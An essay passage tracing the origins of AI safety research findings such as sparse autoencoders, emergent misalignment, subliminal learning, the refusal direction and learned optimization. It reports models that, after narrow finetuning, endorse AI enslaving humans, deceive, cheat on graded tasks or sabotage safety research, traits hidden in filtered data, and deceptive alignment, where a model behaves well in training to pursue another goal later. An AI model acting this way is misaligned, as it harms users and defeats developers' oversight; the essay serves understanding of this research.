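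All of this happened in public. Cunningham and Riggs invited people to join them through the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, and asked for a few thousand dollars to fund their next experiment. Riggs then studied Pythia-70M, a public EleutherAI language model with about 70 million weights. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, he reported more than 600 features in one of the model's layers that each seemed to have a single meaning, and guessed that a better dictionary would find 8,000 to 16,000.

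Cunningham's next post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, does carry the label of the summer 2023 cohort. It introduced the automated scoring that became central to the paper. In the first results for the residual stream, the learned features scored no better than the model's own axes (the individual numbers in its activation vectors). Cunningham traced this to the scoring test, which mixed passages where a feature was highly active with randomly chosen ones. Some axes stayed high throughout a passage, so an explanation like "numeric values" could be enough to distinguish the two kinds of passage without predicting which words in them mattered. When he scored the two kinds separately, the learned features scored higher than the axes on both.

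This diagnosis is reasonable, and it makes sense that whole-passage patterns shouldn't count for much. But he made it after seeing an unwelcome result, so the wider tests in the paper are better evidence than this post.

### What the September paper found

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues covers Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The team trained its autoencoders mainly on the residual stream, which has 512 numbers per position in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so a small group without a laboratory's budget could afford many runs.

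The team scored each feature with a method that OpenAI had published for neurons. They measured the feature's activation on short passages from 50,000 web texts and showed GPT-4 five passages where the feature was highly active. GPT-4 wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation, word by word, in five other highly activating passages and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description gets 1 and a useless one about 0.

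The team compared its features with four other sets of directions:

- the model's own axes
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.

The team compared 150 features from each method and found that the autoencoder's scored much higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA's, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Later features may be harder for GPT-4 to describe because they are often about what the model will write next rather than what it has just read. The autoencoders may instead have worked less well in those layers, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

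The absolute scores were also not very high, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one early layer. The legal-terms feature scored only 0.19, though its description sounds sensible. The results support the claim that these features are easier to interpret than the alternatives, but not the claim that GPT-4 could explain most of what they do.

Automated descriptions also don't show whether the model uses a feature. The team tested this on a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence where Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob". The team ran the model on this sentence and on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then tried to make its predictions on the first sentence match those on the second by editing a few features in the residual stream:

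new vector = old vector + sum over chosen features of (value with Vanessa − value with Bob) × feature

For example, if a feature has the value 3 with Bob and 1 with Vanessa, the edit subtracts twice the feature's direction. The edit works like steering, but the aim is to find which directions matter for the task. An existing search algorithm ranked the features by how much each edit helped.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the team needed fewer edits with autoencoder features than with PCA directions to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and the edits were smaller overall. A dictionary trained without the L1 penalty showed no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. However, sparser dictionaries rebuilt the activations less accurately, so even editing every feature left some distance to the target. The team tested only one simple task and expected the result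 to extend to similar ones, but had not checked.

Individual features gave more intuitive evidence. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as one would hope. Two other features responded to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

A more serious limitation is that the autoencoder leaves out information the model uses. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so it became much worse at predicting text. Their autoencoders also did less well on the MLP sublayers, the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. Many of the features learned there were dead, meaning they never became active.

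### How Anthropic's design differed

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* is dated 4 October 2023. Cunningham's team had used a real language model with several layers, but Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer, the simplest model they thought they did not understand, and studied it in much greater depth. They examined its 512 MLP neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096.

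| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Own model with 1 layer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Weights of encoder and decoder | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| Training data | 5 to 50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
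| Dead features | Left alone | Reset during training |

The choice between the residual stream and the MLP neurons affects how to interpret a good result. A neuron might well correspond to one concept, so Anthropic had to show that its features weren't just neurons. By contrast, there is little reason to expect the individual numbers in the residual stream to mean anything. A method that works on both is more likely to reveal something general about how models store information.

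With tied weights, the encoder detects a feature using the same direction that the decoder uses to rebuild it. Cunningham's team preferred this because they expected the two directions to be nearly the same and because it halves the memory needed. But tied weights can give false readings when features overlap. For example, if feature A is (1, 0) and feature B is (0.6, 0.8), activating only B at strength 1 gives a dot product of 0.6 with A. A negative bias can remove this false reading, but it also weakens true readings.

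An untied encoder can detect A with a different direction, such as (1, −0.75). The dot product is then 1 when only A is active and 0 when only B is, and the decoder can still use (1, 0). In a discussion under Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), one of his co-authors gave this kind of noise removal as an argument for untied weights. The drawback is that a more flexible encoder might exploit patterns the language model doesn't use. Huben thought the available measures of interpretability were too coarse to settle the question. Cunningham's team had already seen tied weights do somewhat worse on MLP activations, so each design may have suited the activations it was used on.

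Anthropic's best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron behaved similarly. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second language model from a different random starting point and looked for matching features. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Cunningham's team did not analyze any single feature as thoroughly, but Anthropic's model was too small to show whether the method would work on models with many layers.

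### Who followed whom

In his comparison, Huben says that both teams followed the Conjecture report's lead, but that he doesn't know how directly it inspired Anthropic. He also recalls that both were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work. His own team clearly built on the report, since its paper says so and Sharkey supervised the project.

Anthropic gives a slightly different account. Bricken and colleagues describe the interim reports, up to and including the September paper, as an independent response to *Toy Models of Superposition*, in parallel with their own. They also write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. This acknowledgement doesn't say that Anthropic got the idea from Conjecture.

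There is good evidence that the Conjecture report did not prompt Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. In a comment under the report, Tristan Hume, one of Anthropic's authors, wrote that the company had recently been working on "very similar things". He said its researchers were also training autoencoders to find sparse features, but were focusing on improving the technique and extending it to real data. He had little to gain from exaggerating this in a friendly comment, and his technical remarks show that Anthropic had tried a comparable score and a different way to initialise the dictionary.

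Anthropic also had its own reasons to use sparse autoencoders. It had first hoped to build models without superposition, but found that even then, a neuron could respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain this with an example of a single neuron and four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron detects only one feature, the model has to guess among three words whenever that feature is absent, and its average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to more than one feature. With that approach ruled out and standard dictionary learning also causing problems, the sparse autoencoder was a natural next choice.

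The groups were in contact, however. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's paper, had commented on the Conjecture report before publication, and the report's appendix tested an idea from his 2022 work on sparse features. Later, at Anthropic, he repeated the report's synthetic-data experiments. Adam Jermyn, another core contributor to Anthropic's paper, gave feedback on drafts of the September paper. The Conjecture report may therefore have influenced how much effort Anthropic put into autoencoders, even if the work had already begun. The dates don't show whether it had that influence.

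Cunningham's MATS project fails the novelty test as a source of a new direction, although many of its results were new. Its question came from Anthropic and its method from Conjecture, which are companies rather than entry programs, and Cunningham's supervisor had co-written the report that introduced the method. The project also fails the test of dependence. Anthropic's paper came out 19 days after the project's September paper. Nobody could have trained dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors, analysed them and written a paper with 24 authors in that time, so Anthropic's work must have been well under way when the September paper came out. Had Cunningham's team never published, other researchers would still have had a detailed demonstration of the method within three weeks.

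One reader of Huben's comparison called this multiple discovery and took it as a sign that many teams were racing for easy results. The point about easy results seems right, though "discovery" is a little strong for two projects that were both pursuing a published suggestion. In a retrospective comment under the Conjecture report, which came before both papers, Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this area of research forward by between 0.1 and 4 months. His estimate is little better than a guess, but he had reason to be generous to his own work, and a paper that appeared about nine months later had much less room to speed up the research.

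### What the fellowship work added

MATS had a smaller part in this project than in Turner's maze study. Its web page for the paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists only Cunningham as a fellow, and he is the only one of the five authors who lists the program as an affiliation. He says in the acknowledgements that the program "greatly helped" him. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs, the funder Open Philanthropy supported Huben, and the team got computing power through EleutherAI. When they posted the paper, the team described it as four months of work by three main researchers, which puts the start at around May 2023, when Cunningham and Riggs were still preparing for the program.

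Still, the program supported an important part of the work, the automated scoring. Cunningham published the first version of it as a MATS fellow, and it allowed the team to compare their method with others instead of only presenting a promising collection of examples. The team directed questions about the scoring and the MLP results to Cunningham, about indirect object identification to Aidan Ewart, and about individual features to Riggs, which suggests how they had divided the project. The paper later passed peer review and appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

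The team may have helped most by making the method easy for others to try. In early 2023, outsiders who wanted to use sparse autoencoders had a report with unpublished code and unclear results on real models. By September, they had working code, results on models anyone could download, and evidence that the features beat several obvious alternatives and that a single graphics processor was enough.

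Anthropic also benefited from this work. Bricken and colleagues worried that their findings from a one-layer model, whose structure is unusually simple, might not carry over to deeper models. They were reassured that others had already found interpretable features in models with several layers, and their review of earlier work describes Riggs and Cunningham's results on the six layers of Pythia-70M.

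## Authors' accounts of findings no one had planned

Cunningham's team set out to test a published suggestion, so the origin of its project is easy to trace. Unplanned findings are harder to trace because we depend on what the people involved wrote or said about how they got there. Good accounts exist for emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding, and for a 2024 finding about how models refuse requests. A third finding, subliminal learning, has the clearest link to an entry program but a much less detailed account of how it began.

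### A model that rated itself as misaligned

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that training a language model on one narrow task, writing insecure code, made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. The model produced statements that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call such a model misaligned because its behaviour goes against human values and its developers' intentions.

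The finding came out of a different project. Two of the authors, Jan Betley and Owain Evans, work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Evans leads. Its researchers wanted to know whether a model can describe a habit it learned from examples that never name the habit. They finetuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and a model trained this way described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The team published these results in January 2025 as *Tell me about yourself*.

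For the same project, the team had also trained models to write code with security flaws. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it gave 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave 40. Evans says this made them think the model might really be misaligned. Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused. Disturbing answers appeared only when the team tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

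Betley told the magazine that it was "a totally accidental finding", and he and his colleagues called it "a coincidental discovery" in their slides for the ICML machine learning conference. He had given much the same account online the week the paper came out, in a comment quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment* by thezvi, a blogger who writes about AI. In that comment, he pointed readers to a table of low alignment scores in the earlier paper. The account therefore doesn't depend on memory alone, because the clue that started the project was on record before anyone knew how much attention the result would get.

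"Accidental" slightly understates the team's role in the finding. They deliberately asked the model about its alignment because they were already studying what models know about themselves. A group that only wanted a model that writes insecure code would have had no reason to ask.

### What the controls ruled out

For the main experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies, without explanation, with code that contains a security vulnerability. The examples never mention misalignment. Afterwards the model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, so the better-known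 20% figure depends partly on which questions the team chose.

The team trained three other models to find the cause. The first was trained on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. The second was trained on the same insecure code as the original model, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed no misalignment in the main tests either. This control is the most informative because only the apparent intention behind the code changed.

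The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The third model, which had learned to accept harmful requests, did roughly the reverse. The two should have behaved alike if the insecure-code model had merely lost its safety training.

Another experiment used sequences of numbers instead of code. The team told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue the sequences. They then removed the instruction and finetuned GPT-4o on the results, which contained numbers with bad associations such as 666 and 911. This also produced some misalignment, mostly when the test questions were formatted like the training examples.

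Two months later, in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) offered a partial explanation. An aligned assistant would rarely write insecure code without saying so, but a malicious one often would, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only about code would fit the examples just as well, but no example rewards the model for staying kind elsewhere, so nothing in the training prevents the malice from spreading.

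Evans has since added an argument about which characters a model finds plausible. Suppose the model is working out what sort of assistant would have written its training examples. By Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

A generally malicious assistant and one that only sabotages code explain the examples equally well, so their relative likelihood depends on how common each kind of character was in the text the model originally learned from. If, hypothetically, generally malicious characters were a hundred times as common in that text, they would remain a hundred times as likely however many examples the model saw.

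A later experiment by the team fits this explanation well. When the prompt format labelled the insecure-code model as an assistant, 58% of its answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 6% when the format labelled it as a second user. The training seems to have changed how the model represents the assistant more than its behaviour in general. Evans still says nobody has a full explanation.

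### Which authors were in a program

Entry programs had a smaller part in this discovery than one might expect from MATS's list of publications. None of the affiliations on the conference slides is an entry program. The slides list Daniel Tan, the second author, under University College London, and Niels Warncke, the third, under the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The other authors worked at Truthful AI, at universities in Warsaw, Toronto and Berkeley, at the UK's AI Security Institute, or independently.

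MATS's entry for the paper by Betley and colleagues lists only Tan as a MATS fellow. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists the paper among its own research. The two listings don't conflict, because a fellow can keep a university affiliation and several organisations can support one paper. But a reader who saw only the MATS entry could easily think the finding came from a MATS project.

The entry doesn't list Tan's cohort. The most likely cohort for a paper published in February 2025 did its research from January to March of that year, according to MATS. The first clue, the low alignment scores, had already appeared in the January paper, so a fellow in that cohort could have worked on the experiments and the writing but would have arrived too late to help find it. If Tan was in an earlier cohort, the program could have contributed more to the finding.

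Tan clearly contributed a lot, since he, Betley and Warncke share equal credit as lead authors. But according to the accounts of the discovery, Betley, Evans and Sztyber-Betley noticed something odd and decided to pursue it. As for the program's role, one fellow probably did some of the work, but the question came from a nonprofit's own research.

### Did anyone expect it?

After the paper came out, some people said online that the result was obvious. Evans had expected this, so before publication his team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

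The respondents' answers are much better evidence of novelty than an author's recollection, because they were given before the respondents could know the result. The team chose the list and reported the outcome itself, but thezvi went through the reactions and found only one earlier paper that might plausibly have anticipated the result. He did not think that paper, the 2024 work on refusal described below, predicted anything like this.

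It is less certain that the field depended on the project. Nobody expected the effect, but finding it took little more than finetuning a model on bad examples and asking it a few ordinary questions. Other groups were already finetuning models on harmful data to study how easily safeguards break. One of them would probably have come across the effect eventually, though perhaps without recognising it.

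### What other groups did with it

Groups with no part in the original project quickly took up the work. By June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London had produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. Quanta Magazine reports that their models gave malicious answers 40% of the time and were also more coherent. The same month, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. It suggests that a model learns many personas, or types of character, from its original training text, and that finetuning on insecure code or incorrect medical advice strengthens a misaligned one. In some cases the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Further finetuning could reverse the misalignment.

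*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2025) examines why models learn broad misalignment more readily than narrow misalignment. The Turner cited here is Ed Turner, not Alex Turner, who worked on steering. Neel Nanda is a co-author, so a MATS mentor was soon working on a problem that had come mostly from outside the programs.

The original team also published an updated account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), in *Nature*, with Tan now fourth of nine authors. It brings together the follow-up studies and reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

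In a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Evans described another result, which concerns how well developers could detect the problem. His team finetuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. No single fact identified anyone, but together they fitted Hitler, and the model began to call itself Hitler and express his politics. A filter that checked the examples one at a time would not have flagged any of them.

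In the other experiment, the team trained a model on recipes that were all normal except for the seafood ones, which contained something poisonous. The mostly good data only appeared to work as a remedy. The model behaved well on ordinary questions, such as suggesting freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A safety test that didn't mention the sea would have missed this behavior.

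In more realistic settings, Anthropic has found that learning to cheat can change a model's behavior broadly or only in certain situations. In one study, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks sabotaged safety research when researchers used it on a real codebase. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them impossible to complete honestly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), the resulting model cheated constantly on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal one. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

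Astral Codex Ten treats this as the opposite of emergent misalignment. It looks more like the seafood result, in which the bad behaviour also stayed close to the context where the model had learned it. Either way, the dispute is now about when the effects of narrow training spread, a question hardly anyone was asking before February 2025. Emergent misalignment is a new research direction by the tests of novelty and uptake, and the credit belongs mainly to Truthful AI.

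### Subliminal learning

Five months after the insecure-code paper, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), with two fellows as lead authors, reported a result nearly as strange. It showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait.

The researchers prompt or finetune a copy of an ordinary model to have some trait, such as a preference for owls. This copy, the teacher, generates sequences of numbers, like "285, 574, 384". The researchers discard anything that breaks a strict format, then finetune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains. The student then names owls as its favourite animal much more often, though its finetuning data contained only numbers. For comparison, the researchers also finetune a student on numbers from a model without the trait.

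The effect held for other animals, for trees and for misalignment, and also when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In the misalignment case, the trait still passed to the student after the team removed numbers such as 666. Neither the researchers reading the data nor language models asked to classify it could reliably detect the trait. This matters because companies routinely train cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones and rely on filtering to remove bad examples.

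A teacher model normally passes on its traits only to a student that comes from the same base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not those based on Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass traits to each other, and the team thinks this is because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. The failure with Qwen2.5 suggests that the numbers did not carry an ordinary hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up.

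The team also proved a theorem that helps explain the limit. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

The idea can be illustrated with a hypothetical model that has two weights, *u* and *w*, both starting at 0. The model's answer to number prompts is *u* + *w*, and its fondness for owls is *w*. Training a teacher to love owls raises its *w* to 1, which also changes its answer to number prompts from 0 to 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to answer 1 to number prompts. Because both weights affect that answer equally, training raises each to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher on numbers and has half its fondness for owls, although its training included no questions about owls.

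A model with a different design, whose answer on numbers is *u* − *w*, would reach the same answer with *u* at 0.5 and *w* at −0.5, and its preference for owls would decrease.

Real training takes many steps and involves billions of weights, so the theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict how strong it will be. "We don't know exactly how it works," Alex Cloud, one of the two lead authors, says in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*.

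The program's role is much clearer here than for emergent misalignment. Cloud and Minh Le, the other lead author, both list the Anthropic Fellows Program as their affiliation, and they write in their summary that they did the research as part of it. The other authors include Evans, Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. According to getthecheckpod's *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*, Le was an independent researcher before the fellowship and later took a full-time job at Anthropic.

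The origin of the question is harder to establish. In its summary, the team calls the phenomenon surprising but doesn't explain who first looked for it or why. The most likely source is the experiment with evil numbers. Researchers had already instructed a model to take on a trait and write number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained another model on the sequences. The obvious doubt was whether the second model had picked up the trait from numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The new study answered that doubt by removing such numbers. Three of its authors had worked on the earlier paper.

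Anthropic scheduled project selection and mentor matching for its first fellows in March 2025, a month after the insecure-code paper appeared. This timing is also consistent with a mentor having proposed the project, but doesn't prove it, since a fellow who had read the paper could have had the same idea. Either way, the question was probably close to what the more senior authors were already thinking about.

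The research on subliminal learning therefore passes the program-role test easily and the novelty test with some reservations. Whatever started the project, it went well beyond the evil-numbers experiment by showing a general effect, proving a theorem and finding that the effect depends on a shared base model. Scientific American and IBM both covered the study, but press coverage does not show that other researchers have built on it.

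### A fallback idea about refusal

A fellow's own idea is easiest to identify in the project on refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that 13 open chat models each represent refusal along a single direction in their activations. Andy Arditi did this work in the winter 2023–24 cohort of Nanda's MATS stream, with Wes Gurnee as a second supervisor.

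The project set out to find the circuit behind refusal, the specific network components that together produce it. Nanda later wrote that the published result was a fallback idea that Arditi came up with, using some of his partial results. The paper hadn't seemed like a big deal to Nanda because he considered it standard wisdom that models represent most concepts as single directions. "I was wrong!" he wrote. By then it had more than 400 citations, more than any other MATS paper he had supervised, and he believed it had inspired at least some research at every leading AI company.

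This account is credible partly because the team described the change of plan in a forum post in April 2024, before anyone could know how the paper would do. The researchers had found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it, so they turned from individual components to features. In a later comment, Nanda credited the new approach to a fellow and admitted that he had underrated it. As the paper's supervisor, he benefits a little from its success, but he would have gained more by claiming that he saw the approach's importance early.

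In this case Nanda's research taste was a poor guide to what others would find useful, and the project succeeded because a fellow was free to try something else when the plan stalled. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that programs can produce ideas their mentors lack.

This case is weaker evidence that programs start new research directions. Nanda underrated the paper because its central idea was already familiar, and he says he often meets people who wrongly believe that it introduced steering vectors. Arditi departed from his mentor's plan, but he moved towards an approach that Turner's stream and several outside groups had been using for at least a year.

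Within days, there was a dispute over how much of this was new. A commenter passed on a claim from Andy Zou, lead author on the 2023 representation engineering paper, that one section of that paper "shows exactly this". The refusal team replied that it had read the section carefully before writing its post and had concluded that its own findings were different. But the post had not cited Zou's paper. The team apologised, added a section on related work, and said it had always planned to cite the paper in the full version.

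Another researcher, who disclosed that he knew the refusal team, thought the team had handled credit poorly at first but that the charge of duplication was wrong. He argued that testing an idea in a new setting and on larger models is original work. This seems the fairest reading. Someone else in the discussion then pointed to their own forum post on refusal, which they believed came before both papers.

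Both sides had an interest in the answer, and they could honestly disagree. Researchers know every detail that sets their own work apart, but they tend to see other people's papers as variations on existing work. Authors are therefore more reliable about who on a team had an idea than about whether the idea was new. Anyone can check whether an idea was new by looking at published papers, as the commenters did here.

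### Stories that never get told

People write about how a project began mainly when it has succeeded. Nanda explained Arditi's fallback idea because hundreds of papers had cited it. Fellows presumably often abandon a plan and try something else that also fails, but nobody interviews them about it. So these cases show that an unplanned project can do very well, but not how often one does or whether programs should encourage fellows to leave the mentor's plan.

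Success can also change what people remember. Turner's maze team partly avoided this problem by publishing its forecasts during the project, including those that later looked too pessimistic. The survey on emergent misalignment provides a similar record. Most projects have nothing like this, and a researcher who remembers being surprised may be recalling other people's surprise instead.

An earlier episode suggests that who leads the work may matter more than the program's format. Evans was a MATS mentor in the winter 2022 cohort, and according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*, the 2023 paper on the "reversal curse" came from his fellows there. The curse is that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. This finding was also unplanned; Evans says the team discovered it during a project on what models can infer from their training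 data. Evans, who asks models odd questions and follows up on the answers, has led work on at least two surprising findings that began as side observations, one with several fellows in a MATS stream and one mostly at his own nonprofit.

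## Shorter cases: inner alignment, developmental interpretability and computational mechanics

In 2018, Evan Hubinger and several other participants in the MIRI Summer Fellows Program started "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper that gave AI safety much of its vocabulary for inner alignment. By the end of 2022 Hubinger was mentoring at MATS, and two fellows from that winter's cohort in his stream now run research organisations, Timaeus and Apollo Research. Programs contributed less directly to these organisations than to the paper, since they came later, from people who had changed direction or met their colleagues at a program.

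### Learned optimization

Training a neural network is a search for weights that score well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens if this search finds a model that itself performs a search.

Hubinger and his co-authors call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through plans or actions for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A model that solves mazes may or may not be one, as Hubinger explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*. It might have learned rules of thumb for when to turn left or right. Or it might look at the whole maze, compare the paths and pick the best one,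 in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta").

A mesa-optimizer has an objective that nobody wrote down. The developers know only that pursuing it led to good scores during training. The paper therefore splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means getting the model's own objective to match the training objective.

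The paper illustrates the second problem with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The developers reward it for reaching doors, but a different objective would have produced exactly the same rewards:

training objective = 1 if the agent reaches a door, otherwise 0

alternative objective = 1 if the agent reaches something red, otherwise 0

In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may go to a door or, just as skilfully, to a red object. The developers could not have learned which to expect from any test in the original mazes.

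The paper calls a more worrying version "deceptive alignment". In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger described it using mazes with a green arrow at the exit. Suppose a model has the goal of reaching the arrow but realises that training rewards it for reaching the exit. It could head for the exit during training, so that training doesn't change its goal, and go after arrows after deployment.

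### From "optimization daemons" to inner alignment

Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute how the paper began. He was an undergraduate on a programming internship at MIRI when he went to the summer program. People there were talking about "optimization daemons", an earlier name for the idea that a trained model might not be optimizing for what its developers trained it to do. He and some other participants studied the problem and wrote the paper.

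Hubinger told the same story more briefly in a later podcast interview, where he named Vladimir Mikulik as one of the people he had worked with at the program. The interviewer remembered being at a conference with Mikulik in 2018, just after the program, when the group was already writing. On the paper's first page, the team credits MIRI with supporting the research but doesn't mention the program. But Hubinger had no obvious reason to invent the connection, which he mentioned in passing while explaining how he got into the field.

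The fellows met and found their question at the program, but they must have done most of the work afterwards. The program lasted a few weeks at most, and the paper came out the following June.

People had discussed the problem publicly since at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Paul Christiano, later of OpenAI, both wrote about it. Hubinger's team said it hoped to replace the "daemons" framework, partly because the term came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the systems sound too human. The team instead offered precise definitions, a list of conditions that make mesa-optimizers more likely, and an argument about when their objectives would go wrong.

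By the novelty test, this is a new treatment of a question that the program's host and its circle were already discussing. The new treatment still matters, because a vague worry is hard to work on. By 2020, according to Hubinger, many people at MIRI, including him, saw inner alignment as the main obstacle to making scaled-up machine learning safe. Christiano and others were already writing about the problem, so it would probably have become a research topic without the summer program, but perhaps later and under a different name.

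### The agent that ran past the coin

For two years after Hubinger's paper, inner alignment had plenty of theory but no clear experimental example. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to produce some. They later renamed the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards.)

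Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. The team trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels so that it had to learn to play well rather than memorise a series of moves. Then they put the coin in random places.

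The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes bumping into the coin and collecting it on the way. In training, going to the coin and going to the end had always earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go to the end. Koch and colleagues argue that such a failure is potentially more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal uses its skills to pursue that goal, whereas a clumsy agent can only cause accidents.

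The team also trained agents with the coin in a random place some of the time. Doing this just 2% of the time cut the rate at which agents skipped the coin by about two thirds, although the agents died or got stuck more often.

A later version of the paper examines the agent's two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The team then let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. An actor pursuing what the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it got that far. The critic had learned the wrong goal, "get to the wall", and the actor had learned a different wrong goal, "move right".

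A success rate alone could easily hide all this, because an agent can pick up the coin in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent would get the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%.

Koch and colleagues define an agent's goal as whatever description of its aims best predicts its behaviour. As they acknowledge, an agent could run past the coin without searching through plans, so the experiments don't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer. The experiments therefore demonstrate a broader problem than the one Hubinger had described.

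### AI Safety Camp's part

The link to AI Safety Camp is much better documented than the one between Hubinger's paper and the MIRI program. The team thanks the camp's organisers for "bringing the authors of this paper together", and the camp helped fund the work. When the results appeared on the forum LessWrong in June 2021, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), the team described itself as a group from that year's camp. (The first username is Jack Koch's.)

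The paper also lists who had which idea. Koch and Lauro Langosco independently proposed demonstrating the effect. Lee Sharkey, who later supervised the sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham's team, suggested the set of games and came up with the CoinRun experiment. Hubinger, who was not on the team, had suggested the maze in which the cheese is always in the same corner. Turner's stream later steered networks from that experiment. Another experiment, in which the agent hoards keys it doesn't need instead of opening chests, came from a 2019 forum post by Matthew Barnett. Hubinger and Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, advised the team throughout.

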